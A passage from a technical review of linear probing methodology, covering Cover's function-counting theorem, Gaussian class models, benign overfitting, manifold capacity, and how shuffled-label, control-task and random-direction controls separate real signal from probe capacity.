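In this model, no method can do better on average than using the class means. If |μ| is known and every direction is equally likely before seeing the data, the probability of the data depends on μ only through its dot product with Σ y_i x_i. The best guess for the direction of μ is then the direction of that sum, so the best average accuracy with 400 examples is 86%, even though someone who knew μ would reach 98%.

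Other probes fall below the ceiling by different amounts. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) studied the same two-Gaussian model and considered a hyperplane picked uniformly at random from all the interpolators, meaning those that classify every training point correctly. They proved that at small enough loads, all but an exponentially small fraction of these hyperplanes have nearly the same accuracy on new points. Their equations for this typical accuracy have no closed solution, but solving them numerically for N = 400, d = 4,096 and |μ| = 2 gives a cosine of about 0.12 between the hyperplane's normal vector and μ, and an accuracy of about 60%.

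So when the signal allows 86% accuracy, a typical hyperplane that fits the training examples perfectly reaches only 60%. The gap widens at lower loads, because the typical hyperplane's cosine with μ shrinks in proportion to N/d, while the class-mean probe's shrinks in proportion to the square root of N/d.

Chen and El Alaoui also simulated two practical methods with d = 3,000, |μ| = 1 and between 30 and 3,000 examples. One was gradient descent on the logistic loss, and the other looked for the hyperplane with the highest average score among those that separate the training points. Both beat the typical hyperplane at every load. The training method matters here because most of the hyperplanes it could have returned are much worse.

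Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney earlier argued that good classifiers are abundant among those that fit the training data perfectly. Chen and El Alaoui trace their disagreement with this argument to one of its assumptions, which holds only if the distance between the two classes grows with the dimension. The typical hyperplane that fits the data is accurate when the classes are far enough apart, but not when the network represents the concept only weakly.

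### Exact fits and double descent

In practice, people use some rule to choose among the hyperplanes that fit the training data perfectly. One rule is to take the smallest-norm w that solves w · x_i = y_i for every training example. Gradient descent on the squared error reaches this solution if it starts from zero.

Its accuracy in the Gaussian model follows from splitting w into a part of length a along μ and a remainder v at right angles to it. The part along μ gives example i a score of a(|μ| + g_i), where g_i is the noise in that direction, and v has to make up the difference between this and 1. The shortest v that does so for N examples in d dimensions has

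$$|v|^2 \approx \frac{N}{d-N}\left[(1-a|\mu|)^2 + a^2\right].$$

Choosing a to minimise a² + |v|² gives

$$\cos^2(w,\mu) \approx \left(1 - \frac{N}{d}\right)\frac{|\mu|^2}{|\mu|^2 + d/N}.$$

This is the class-mean result multiplied by 1 − N/d. At N = 400 the extra factor makes little difference, and accuracy is 84%. As N grows, the class-mean result improves but 1 − N/d shrinks. Accuracy peaks at 89% with about 1,270 examples, falls to 61% with 4,000, and is close to 50% at N = d, where only one exact solution is left and its noise is enormous. Beyond N = d an exact fit is generally impossible, and ordinary least squares improves again, reaching 91% at N = 2d.

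Statisticians call this pattern double descent, because the error falls, rises and falls again. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) derives it precisely for least-squares regression, both for inputs with correlated coordinates and for inputs passed through a random one-layer neural network. A researcher who fits a probe by unpenalised least squares, with about as many examples as the model has dimensions, could wrongly conclude that the layer contains almost no information about the concept. In this example, she would get a lower error by throwing away two thirds of her data, and a still lower one by adding a penalty.

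### The maximum-margin probe

A support vector machine avoids the worst of this because it requires only that each training score be at least the margin, and some examples can exceed it. Gardner's capacity α(κ) tells us how large the margin can be. A probe whose cosine with μ is c already has an advantage of c|μ| on each example, so it needs only κ − c|μ| from the noise. And only a share 1 − c² of its squared length is free to fit the noise. It can reach margin κ if

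$$\frac{N}{d} \le (1-c^2)\,\alpha(\kappa - c|\mu|).$$

The support vector machine's solution has the c that allows the largest κ. For N = 400, c is 0.50 and the margin is 3.6, compared with 3.0 for random labels. For N = 4,000, c is 0.74.

Montanari and colleagues proved results of this kind in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (2019) for normally distributed inputs whose labels depend on one direction. Their theorem gives the load below which a positive margin is possible, the size of the margin, and the error on new points. It extends Candès and Sur's threshold from logistic labels to a wider class of labels.

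| Probe | Cosine with μ, N = 400 | Held-out accuracy, N = 400 | Cosine with μ, N = 4,000 | Held-out accuracy, N = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 0.53 | 86% | 0.89 | 96% |
| Maximum margin | 0.50 | 84% | 0.74 | 93% |
| Minimum-norm exact fit | 0.50 | 84% | 0.14 | 61% |
| Typical separating hyperplane | 0.12 | 60% | 0.48 | 83% |

The figures all come from the large-d formulas with |μ| = 2. The last one is less certain than the others because Chen and El Alaoui's proof covers only loads below some unspecified value.

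Logistic regression with a ridge penalty (the penalty on large weights described earlier) falls between the first two rows and approaches the class means as the penalty grows, so the heaviest possible penalty is best in this model.

### When the noise is unequal

That last conclusion depends on the noise having the same variance in every direction, which isn't true of real activations. Suppose there are two coordinates and unlimited data, and the class averages are ±1 in both, but the noise has standard deviation 1 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second. The class-mean probe weights the two equally and gets 58% of new points right. The best probe gives the second coordinate a hundredth of the weight of the first and gets 84%. Logistic regression can learn to give less weight to a noisy coordinate, which a class-mean probe can't do. This is probably why the class-mean probe ranked last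 for accuracy in Gao and colleagues' comparison.

Unequal variances can also make an exact fit less costly. Bartlett and colleagues, in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), worked out when a minimum-norm fit to noisy data still predicts well. List the variances of the inputs along their principal directions from largest to smallest, as λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and set aside the first k. The effective rank of the rest is

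$$R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2},$$

which equals the number of remaining directions if they all have the same variance and is smaller if a few dominate. Overfitting is benign if some k much smaller than N leaves an R_k much larger than N. The probe then learns the pattern from the k large directions and absorbs the errors in the labels by making small adjustments in a great many small ones, which new examples barely use.

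In the equal-variance model, R₀ equals d, which is about ten times N with 400 examples and about equal to N with 4,000. The exact fit loses only two points of accuracy with 400 examples because R₀ is so much larger than N.

"Benign" has a narrow meaning in this literature. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) compares the exact fit with the best-tuned ridge penalty and shows that, if R_k is large relative to N for some small k, the two predict about equally well, even when the tuned model can't learn the target. With random labels, for example, both are useless. A researcher can therefore use the result to conclude that the choice of penalty matters little, but not that her probe has found anything.

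### Probes on language models

Two papers from 2026 give some idea of how far these results apply to language models, although neither was designed to test the theory.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared logistic and difference-of-means probes on medical questions in four models. It trained both on the same facts and tested both on a held-out 20% of facts, written in several styles. The two probes had similar AUROC in every style except clinical notes, whose clipped shorthand is unlike the textbook prose of the training examples. On those notes, the difference-of-means probe had a higher AUROC in all four models, by 0.07 on average.

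The paper suggests that the ridge penalty made the logistic probe rely too heavily on the textbook style. But a heavier penalty would have moved the logistic probe towards the difference of means, so a penalty that was too light seems a likelier cause. The class-mean probe has less freedom to fit quirks of the training style, which would matter more as the test examples get further from the training ones.

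*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes to predict when a model needs to call an outside tool. Across ridge penalties from 1 to 100,000, held-out AUROC hardly changed between 10 and 10,000 and declined modestly at either end. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 900 training examples make a load of about 0.22. The Gaussian model also predicts that the penalty has little effect at loads this low.

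The paper also retrained the probes on random subsets of the training data. With only 90 examples, AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 in the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.823 with 90 examples, 0.885 with 225 and 0.927 with all 900.

We can compare this curve with the Gaussian model, where the AUROC of a class-mean probe is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,|\mu|^2}{\sqrt{|\mu|^2 + d/N}}\right).$$

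An AUROC of 0.823 with 90 examples corresponds to |μ| of about 2.15, if the probe reads the whole activation vector at one layer. The model then predicts 0.915 with 225 examples and 0.985 with 900. The real probe learned quickly at first but then improved much less than this. Unequal noise could produce such a curve, because a probe that depends on a few strong directions needs few examples to find them and gains little from the thousands of other directions. Labels that no hyperplane predicts perfectly could also produce it.

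## What changes when activations occupy only part of the space?

Activation vectors can fail Cover's general-position condition. Hyperplanes can then produce fewer than C(N,d) labelings, even when the probe has far more weights than there are examples.

### How activation vectors break general position

The simplest case is a repeated vector. A probe gives identical vectors the same output, so it can't fit two examples that share a vector but have opposite labels. Suppose 400 activation vectors include ten pairs of duplicates, and the 390 distinct vectors are linearly independent. A labeling is then separable exactly when both members of every pair have the same label. A random labeling meets this condition with probability 2^−10, or about one in a thousand, even though the probe has ten weights per example.

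Duplicate activations are common at the bottom of a network. For example, statements that all end in a full stop have the same starting vector at that token. (In models such as GPT-2, the starting vector also depends on the token's position, so there would be one vector per sentence length.) Probing every token of a text also produces duplicates, because common words such as "the" occur hundreds of times.

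Templates cause a subtler kind of dependence. Suppose a researcher fills in "X is the capital of Y" with 20 cities and 20 countries, which gives 400 statements. Suppose also that at some layer the vector at the final token is just a sum of a part for the city, a part for the country and a constant:

$$x(\text{city}, \text{country}) = a_{\text{city}} + b_{\text{country}} + c.$$

Then

$$x(\text{Paris}, \text{France}) + x(\text{Rome}, \text{Italy}) = x(\text{Paris}, \text{Italy}) + x(\text{Rome}, \text{France}).$$

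The two true statements have the same sum as the two false ones, like the two diagonals of a square. This is XOR again, so no hyperplane can separate the true statements from the false ones. In this model, a labeling is separable exactly when no two cities and two countries form such a pattern. The 400 vectors span at most 39 dimensions, counting the bias, whatever the width of the model. (There are 20 city parts and 20 country parts, but adding a constant to all of the first and subtracting it from all of the second changes nothing.)

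Real activation vectors aren't exact sums, because every layer contains nonlinear steps. But they could be close to sums in an early layer, where information about both names has reached the final token and the model has done little with it.

Activation vectors from tokens in the same prompt are correlated, since each depends on the tokens before it, but they are usually still linearly independent. But researchers often give all the tokens of a prompt the same label, so there are far fewer independent labels than vectors. Activations also vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, which leaves them in general position but makes most of the separating hyperplanes fragile.

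### Bounds for any set of points

Two numbers describe how far a set of vectors is from general position. The rank r is the dimension of their span. The Kruskal rank s is the largest number such that every s of the vectors are linearly independent. For example, three points on a line in the plane have enlarged vectors of rank 2 and Kruskal rank 2. Adding a fourth point off the line raises the rank to 3 but leaves the Kruskal rank at 2.

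In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei prove that the number of separable dichotomies is exactly C(N,s) when r = s. When 0 < s < r, it lies strictly between two values of Cover's formula:

$$C(N,s) < \text{number of separable dichotomies} < C(N,r).$$

If s = 0, one of the vectors is zero, and no dichotomy is separable because every hyperplane through the origin contains that vector.

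The starting point is an exact count of the separable dichotomies. A subset of the vectors is called odd if its size exceeds its rank by an odd number. The number of separable dichotomies of N vectors is 2^N minus twice the number of odd subsets. With three points in a row, the only odd subset is the full set, which has three vectors and rank 2, so there are 8 − 2 = 6 separable dichotomies. The two that fail are those that put the middle point in one class and the outer points in the other. The corners of a square also have one odd subset, the full set, with four vectors and rank 3, so there are 16 − 2 = 14.

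The proof of the bounds removes one vector and projects the others onto the subspace orthogonal to it, as Cover's recurrence does. If the removed vector belongs to one of the smallest dependent sets, the projection lowers both the rank and the Kruskal rank by exactly one, so the proof can use induction on the number of vectors.

The corners of a cube show how wide the bounds can be. With a bias, the eight corners have rank 4. No three of them lie on a line, but the four corners of a face lie on a plane, so the Kruskal rank is 3. The bounds are therefore C(8,3) = 58 and C(8,4) = 128. The true count is 104, the number of logical functions of three inputs that a threshold unit can compute. The odd subsets are:

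- the 12 sets of four corners that lie on one plane (six faces and six diagonal rectangles)
- all 56 sets of five corners
- all 8 sets of seven corners

This makes 76 odd subsets, and 256 − 2 × 76 = 104.

For the 400 statements built from cities and countries, the bounds are much further apart. The rank is 39, but the Kruskal rank is 3, because the smallest dependent set is the four statements that pair two cities with two countries. The number of separable labelings therefore lies between 159,602 and about 5 × 10^53. There are 2.6 × 10^120 labelings in total, so a random one is separable with probability below 10^−66, although the load of 0.098 would have suggested that a perfect fit was certain.

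The lower bound is often of little use for activation vectors. A single pair of duplicates lowers the Kruskal rank to 1, and the bound then guarantees only C(N,1) = 2 separable labelings for any N. The upper bound is more helpful, because a researcher can compute the rank of her matrix of enlarged activation vectors. If the rank for her 400 statements were 200, at most half of all labelings would be separable, and if it were 170, at most about one in 750 would be.

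A smaller rank always makes a chance fit less likely. Saglam and colleagues' abstracts imply loads of 6 and above, based on each model's full width. If the vectors span fewer dimensions, the loads are higher, and the perfect separations are even harder to explain by chance.

### Linear span and intrinsic dimension

Researchers often assume that real data lie on or near a set of much lower dimension than the space that contains it. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* extends the separating capacity to this case, defining it as the largest N for which at least half of all dichotomies are separable for almost every choice of N points from the set. Häberle and Bölcskei show that this capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions spanned by any part of the set that has a nonzero chance of containing a random point.

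An extreme example shows why the smallest span matters. Suppose every activation vector lies on one of 4,096 perpendicular axes, one for each feature. The capacity for hyperplanes through the origin is then only 2. They can produce two of the four labelings of two points on the same axis, but only two of the eight labelings of three such points. If 400 points lie on 400 different axes, however, all 2^400 labelings are separable. The capacity is low because it must hold even when all the points fall on the same axis, which is possible but very unlikely.

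More generally, if each vector combines s feature directions from a larger collection, and any s of these directions are linearly independent, the capacity is 2s regardless of the width. This is a worst-case guarantee over samples. A typical sample spread over many combinations of features can have far more separable labelings, so the rank and Kruskal rank of the actual sample are more informative about a particular probe.

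The number of dimensions here is the linear span, and a curved set can span many more dimensions than its own. Consider the curve of points

$$(1,\ t,\ t^2,\ \dots,\ t^{d-1}),$$

which is one-dimensional because a single number t gives the position along it. For a point on this curve, the probe's output w · x is a polynomial in t of degree at most d − 1. Such a polynomial changes sign at most d − 1 times, and the right choice of weights puts those changes in any of the gaps between the points. To choose a labeling with k changes, we choose the label of the first point and k of the N − 1 gaps. The number of separable labelings is therefore

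$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k},$$

which is Cover's formula. The curve has one dimension, but its capacity is 2d, as for points scattered throughout the space.

Common methods estimate the intrinsic dimension of activations from the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. For the curve above, they would return about 1, given enough points. For smooth curved sets, Häberle and Bölcskei show only that the separating capacity is at least twice the intrinsic dimension. The upper limit depends on how much the set bends. An estimate of 20 for a layer of width 4,096 therefore would not show that the capacity is 40 instead of 8,194.

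### When most directions have very little variance

Principal component analysis measures variance, not linear span or intrinsic dimension. If the variance is exactly zero in some directions, the rank falls and so does Cover's count, but tiny nonzero variance leaves both unchanged. Stretching or squeezing the activations along any direction doesn't change which labelings are separable, because the probe can adjust its weights to compensate, although squeezing reduces the margin.

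A formula for random labels shows by how much. Suppose the activation vectors are normally distributed with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along their principal directions. Ignoring the bias, the minimum-norm exact fit puts every example at a distance of about √μ from the hyperplane, where μ solves

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \mu} = N.$$

Each direction contributes between 0 and 1 to the sum. A direction with variance much larger than μ counts as almost a whole dimension, and one with variance much smaller than μ counts as almost nothing. If all d directions have variance 1, the margin is √(d/N − 1). For N = 400 and d = 4,096 this is 3.0, which agrees with Gardner's formula.

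Suppose that 100 directions hold 99% of the variance and the other 3,996 share the remaining 1%, with the same total variance as before. The strong directions can satisfy only about 100 of the 400 conditions, so the weak ones must satisfy the other 300, and the margin falls to 0.36. If the weak directions shared only 0.01% of the variance, the margin would be 0.036. Every labeling of the 400 points is still separable in both cases.

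The table compares four ways of distributing the variance over 4,096 directions. The effective rank is R₀ from the theory of benign overfitting.

| How the variance is distributed | Exact rank | Effective rank R₀ | Margin of an exact fit to 400 random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4,096 | 4,096 | 3.0 |
| In proportion to 1/i for the i-th direction | 4,096 | 48 | 2.0 |
| 99% in 100 directions | 4,096 | 102 | 0.36 |
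| In proportion to 1/i² | 4,096 | 2.5 | 0.19 |

The effective rank is a poor guide to the margin. The second row has less than half the effective rank of the third but more than five times the margin, because its variance falls off slowly and thousands of directions still have a useful amount. With an effective rank of 48, the probe can fit all 400 random labels with a comfortable margin, not just the 96 or so suggested by doubling the effective rank.

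When there is a clear gap between strong and weak directions, the number of strong ones sets a different threshold from Cover's. In the third row, the probe can fit about 8,200 random labels if any margin will do. If it has to keep a margin of at least 1, the argument behind Gardner's formula, applied to unequal variances, gives a limit of only about 170 random labels, a little less than twice the number of strong directions. With equal variances, the limit at the same margin is about 2,100.

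If the researcher's 400 statements came from a layer like this, a perfect fit alone would still be uninformative, but a perfect fit with a margin of 1 would be strong evidence against random labels. To apply this to her own layer, she would have to measure its variances. She could also refit the probe on shuffled labels and compare the margins, which needs no assumption about how the activations are distributed.

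### Why software can miss a separating hyperplane

The size of the margin also affects whether a training algorithm finds a separating hyperplane when one exists. If the longest training vector has length L and a hyperplane through the origin separates the points with margin κ, the perceptron rule makes at most (L/κ)² corrections before it finds a separating hyperplane. The vectors in the table have length about 64, so the limit is about 450 corrections when the variances are equal and about 32,000 when 100 directions hold 99% of the variance.

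Rounding leads to the most extreme case. Researchers often store activations in a 16-bit format that keeps about eight binary digits of each number. The rounding errors amount to about two millionths of the total squared length of the vectors, and they spread over all directions. So even if the original 400 vectors lay exactly in a 100-dimensional subspace, the stored ones would almost certainly be linearly independent, and every labeling would be separable. The margin would be about 0.005, though, and the limit on the number of corrections would be about 140 million. (Exact duplicates are unaffected, because identical vectors round to identical vectors.)

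This matters for the eight layers where Gao and colleagues couldn't separate Cities or CounterFact, either because the vectors were linearly dependent or because the algorithm stopped too early. Nearly dependent vectors would make these two causes hard to distinguish, because a separating hyperplane would exist but with only a tiny margin. The rank alone might not settle which happened, since it depends on how small a singular value the software treats as zero. Singular values measure how far the set of vectors extends along each of its principal directions. Printing all of them would show whether they drop sharply and how far.

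### Counting groups instead of points

Cover's count includes labelings that no researcher would use, such as those that give different labels to activation vectors from paraphrases of the same statement. The relevant labelings give all paraphrases of a statement the same label.

Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, extended Cover's proof to points that come in groups, where all points in a group have the same label. Every group has the same number of points and the same angles between them, but its position and orientation are random. They calculate the average number of labelings, over positions and orientations, that a hyperplane through the origin can produce without splitting any group.

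For groups of two, let θ be the angle between the two vectors of a pair. A random hyperplane through the origin leaves both on the same side with probability

$$\psi = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}.$$

Let C₂(G,d) be the average number of such labelings for G pairs. To add a pair, first add one of its points. By Cover's argument this gives C₂(G,d) + C₂(G,d−1) labelings. Some of them come from hyperplanes that also pass through the second point, and there are C₂(G,d−1) + C₂(G,d−2) of these, by the same argument with one dimension fewer. These can all be extended, because a small tilt puts the second point on whichever side the first is on. Of the remaining labelings, a share ψ happen to have the second point on the correct side already. Adding up,

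$$C_2(G+1,d) = \psi\, C_2(G,d) + C_2(G,d-1) + (1-\psi)\, C_2(G,d-2).$$

The three coefficients add up to 2. Dividing by 2 turns them into the probabilities that a new pair uses up zero, one or two dimensions, in the same way that a single point uses up zero or one. The average is

$$\frac12 + \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

dimensions per pair, so the capacity is approximately one over this. It is 2 pairs per dimension when the two vectors coincide, 1.5 when they are 30 degrees apart, 1 when they are perpendicular and close to 2/3 when they point in nearly opposite directions. Rotondo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on random pairs to check the theory, and the capacity formula was within 1% of the value from their exact count in as few as five dimensions.

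For groups of k points, they derive

$$\text{capacity} \approx \frac{1}{k - \frac12 - \sum_{l=2}^{k}\tilde\psi_l},$$

where the l-th term of the sum is the probability that a random hyperplane keeps the l-th point with the first l − 1 points, given that it hasn't split those. If all the points of a group coincide, every one of these probabilities is 1 and the capacity is 2 again. The formula agrees well with simulations for triangles, but it becomes less accurate for the widest ones. At the widest angles possible for equilateral triangles it gives 0.46 groups per dimension, compared with 0.4 for whole planes.

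### Manifold capacity

The figure for planes comes from a theory that physicists and neuroscientists developed for vision. The image of a cat changes with lighting, position and angle, so a brain or a network represents "this cat" as a region of activity patterns, called an object manifold. A downstream neuron that recognises cats has to put the entire region on one side of its hyperplane.

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015) used Gardner's method in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* to calculate how many such regions a hyperplane can classify. They modelled each region as a D-dimensional ball around a random centre. The radius R is measured relative to the typical length of the centre vector, so at R = 1 a region extends as far from its centre as the centre typically is from the origin. Each ball has a random label that all its points share.

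With D = 1 the balls are line segments, and the number of dimensions that each uses up is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac12 + \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan R.$$

This is the formula for pairs, since a segment lies on one side of a hyperplane exactly when both its endpoints do. The angle θ between the endpoints x + Ru and x − Ru is 2 arctan R when x and u are perpendicular and equally long. As R grows, the capacity falls from 2 to 2/3. In the limit, the segments become infinite lines, and the hyperplane must be parallel to all of them. With G lines, this leaves d − G dimensions for classifying the G centres, so G can be at most 2(d − G), which means G ≤ 2d/3.

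For D-dimensional balls of radius R, the capacity is 2/(D + 1) at R = 1. When R is unbounded, each ball uses up D + 1/2 dimensions, because the weights have to be perpendicular to all D directions in which the ball extends. When D is large and R is small, a ball behaves like a single point that needs an extra margin of R√D, and Gardner's formula gives the capacity at that margin. A region that varies a little in many directions can therefore be as hard to classify as one that varies a lot in a few.

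The theory helps when a researcher takes many tokens from each prompt. Suppose she trains a probe on 40 tokens from each of 400 prompts, which gives 16,000 token vectors at width 4,096 and a load of 3.9. If she labelled each token at random, the labels would be separable with probability below 10^−800. That bound does not apply if each prompt's tokens share one random label, so a perfect fit may then be much weaker evidence than the bound suggests. The 40 tokens of a prompt span at most 39 dimensions around their mean, so D is at most 39, and the capacity depends on how far the tokens lie from that mean.

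| Radius R of each prompt's tokens | Capacity (prompts per weight) | Prompts with random labels that a probe can fit, d = 4,097 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all tokens identical) | 2 | 8,194 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | about 3,400 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 205 |
| Unbounded | 0.025 | 104 |

If each prompt's tokens lie at a distance of at most 0.3 times the centre's length from their mean, a probe can almost certainly fit 400 meaningless prompt labels perfectly across all 16,000 tokens. If they spread out as far as R = 1, the formula for balls gives a capacity of 205 prompts, and a perfect fit to 400 would be surprising. The true capacity is somewhat higher, because a set of 40 points takes up less room than the ball that contains it. The researcher would need to measure the spread within her prompts to know which case applies.

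Real prompts also differ from the model because they share words. The token "the" has similar vectors in many prompts, and if those prompts have different labels, the probe must separate vectors that lie close together. This makes a chance fit harder than the table suggests. Chung and colleagues' calculation assumes that the centres and directions of the balls are random and independent of one another.

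## Which controls separate a real signal from the probe's own capacity?

Researchers usually check a probe with a control, which repeats the experiment with the signal removed or replaced. A control is informative only if it could have failed. Shuffling the labels, one of the most common controls, gives the same reassuring result for almost any probe, so it helps to work out what would make each control fail.

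### Shuffled labels

The researcher with 500 statements can replace every label with a coin toss, train on 400 statements and test on the other 100. The expected held-out accuracy is 50% whether the probe has 4,097 weights or three, so it doesn't measure capacity. Training accuracy does, but she can already use Cover's theorem to predict when it will be perfect.

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, used this control to test whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, detect that an image is missing. For nine models, they recorded the activation vector at the last text token for 1,000 questions, once with the real image and once with a black one. At the best layer of every model, a linear probe separated the two conditions with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of at least 0.99.

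To test the objection that any two sets of inputs might be separable in this way, they took the 1,000 real-image vectors for three of the models, randomly labelled half of them 0 and the other half 1, and reduced the vectors to 128 principal components. They trained the same kind of probe by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth and repeats this until every example has been tested. Averaged over layers, balanced accuracy was between 0.478 and 0.486.

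This doesn't answer the objection, because the held-out score had to be close to 0.5. A random split produces two halves of the same set of inputs, whereas the objection was about two different sets. With 800 training examples and 129 weights, each probe probably got about two thirds of its training labels right, and its held-out score would have been about 0.5 even if it had got them all right. A more useful control replaced the black images with random noise, which has more natural pixel statistics, and the probe still reached 0.99. Probing for the difference between two collections of ordinary photographs would answer the objection directly.

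Shuffling the labels is a good way to detect leakage, which is when information about the test labels gets into the training procedure. Suppose the researcher uses all 500 statements to pick the 127 of 4,096 coordinates that best predict the labels, and only then splits the statements into 400 for training and 100 for testing. If the coordinates are independent and the labels are coin tosses, a class-mean probe on the chosen coordinates will score about 85% on the test statements, because those coordinates match the test labels by chance as well as the training labels. Running the whole procedure on shuffled labels exposes the mistake, because the control scores 85% too. But if she picks the coordinates with the real labels and shuffles only before training, the control scores 50% and she misses the mistake.

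Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) also ran this control in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They probed five models for properties of a story that affect how people assign blame, such as whether a character acted intentionally. Probes for intention and for obligation approached 90% balanced accuracy in the larger models, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%. The control is some evidence that the pipeline doesn't leak, but it can't show whether the probes detect intention or something else in the stories that is correlated with it.

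### Control tasks and selectivity

Held-out accuracy can reveal memorization only if the random labels are attached to something that occurs in both the training set and the test set. John Hewitt and Percy Liang did this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from its activation vector. Their control task assigns a random part of speech to every word in the vocabulary and relabels the whole text to match. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the word "walk" to explain why memorization is a problem. A probe could learn to label the vector for "walk" as a verb even if the vector contains no grammatical information. In the control task, "walk" might be an adjective every time it occurs, and a probe can learn this only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label.

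Selectivity is the difference between the two held-out accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Cover's theorem suggests how much a linear probe can memorize in a control task. Suppose there are two labels and a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. Each different word is then one point, and a probe with 4,097 weights can fit random labels for about 8,200 words. It will also label every later occurrence of those words correctly, so its held-out accuracy will be 100%. In practice a word's vector changes with its context, which lowers the capacity, as it did for the groups of tokens from one prompt.

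Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, a language model, were not selective. Linear probes reached about the same part-of-speech accuracy as small neural networks and were more selective. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorization, didn't make the neural networks more selective, although other kinds of regularization did. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second but substantially less selective, which complicated the comparison of the two layers.

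A control task can measure memorization only if inputs recur with the same random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. If each input appears only once, with its own random label, this is the same as label shuffling. Test accuracy on a two-class control is then 50% however much the probe can memorize, and selectivity is just test accuracy on the real task minus 50 points.

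A researcher who probes for truth can build a proper control task from the names in her statements. Suppose the statements mention 50 cities, ten times each. She tosses a coin for each city, gives all ten of its statements the resulting label, and splits the statements at random into training and test sets. A high control score means the probe can identify a city and memorise its label. This matters if some cities appear mostly in true statements, because the probe could then get good accuracy on truth from the names alone. A high score is harmless if every city appears in five true and five false statements, since the name then doesn't help predict truth.

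### What does low selectivity mean?

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured the selectivity of probes on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. They trained linear probes and small neural networks to predict a word's lexeme (its base form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. For the control, they gave every word form a random label.

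| Property | Accuracy of linear probes | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Lexeme | 0.8–1.0 in early layers, then falling | close to 0 |
| Inflection | about 0.9–1.0 throughout (English) | 0.4–0.6 |

Li and Subramani interpret the first row as showing that the high accuracy for lexemes comes mostly from surface correlations. However, "walked" belongs to "walk" wherever it occurs, so predicting the lexeme means looking up a label for each word form, as in the control task. A probe that can do one can do the other, so selectivity should be near zero even if the activations identify every word perfectly. The probe can do well on the control task only if the activations identify the words. Li and Subramani also note that there are many more lexemes than inflections, so predicting lexemes and predicting inflections are not equally difficult.

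In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that a control task always gives "love" the same label, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best possible model for a control task therefore memorizes the label of each word it has seen and guesses the most common label for the rest. Context helps on the real task but not on the control task, so subtracting one accuracy from the other compares two different kinds of problem.

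*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts a model for a word's part of speech. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, 19.8 points below its score on the real task. Ranked by this gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst method tested, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper attributed the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. That assumption is doubtful because a representation that identifies the word already provides much of the information needed to predict its random label.

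High selectivity is good evidence that a probe is doing more than looking up labels for recurring items. Low selectivity can mean either that the probe is memorizing or that the item determines the property.

Control labels can also be based on something other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activation vectors taken from a model's written-out reasoning. The probes predict whether the model recovers the right answer when a vector is copied into another run (patching). Patching succeeds more often with vectors from early in the reasoning than with later ones, so a probe could score well using only a vector's position.

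The paper uses two controls to separate a real signal from the probe's capacity. One gives all the vectors at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate, so a probe can still use position to predict the labels. All 50 probes scored higher than this second control, by an average AUROC gap of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position can't explain this gap.

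### Random directions, random projections and untrained networks

Another kind of control keeps the real labels and replaces the probe or the activations with something random.

In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction. In the Gaussian example, where the best probe was 98% accurate, a random direction would be about 51% accurate. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a projection onto a random direction mostly reflects the directions with the most variance. If a random direction separates the classes well, they probably differ in some large, crude way, such as length or format, and the probe's success is unsurprising.

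Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe for whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use, taking the average difference between 16 matched pairs of prompts. They also had another language model score each response from 0 to 3 for signs that the model knew it was being tested. At the layer where the probe's scores correlated most strongly with these ratings, the correlation was below 0.19 in all six models. Random directions, with the same search over layers, did about as well. Their correlations were higher than the probe's in four models and lower in two, Qwen3-32B (0.134 against 0.188) and Olmo3-7B (0.124 against 0.159). Without the random directions, 0.188 might have been mistaken for a weak but real connection.

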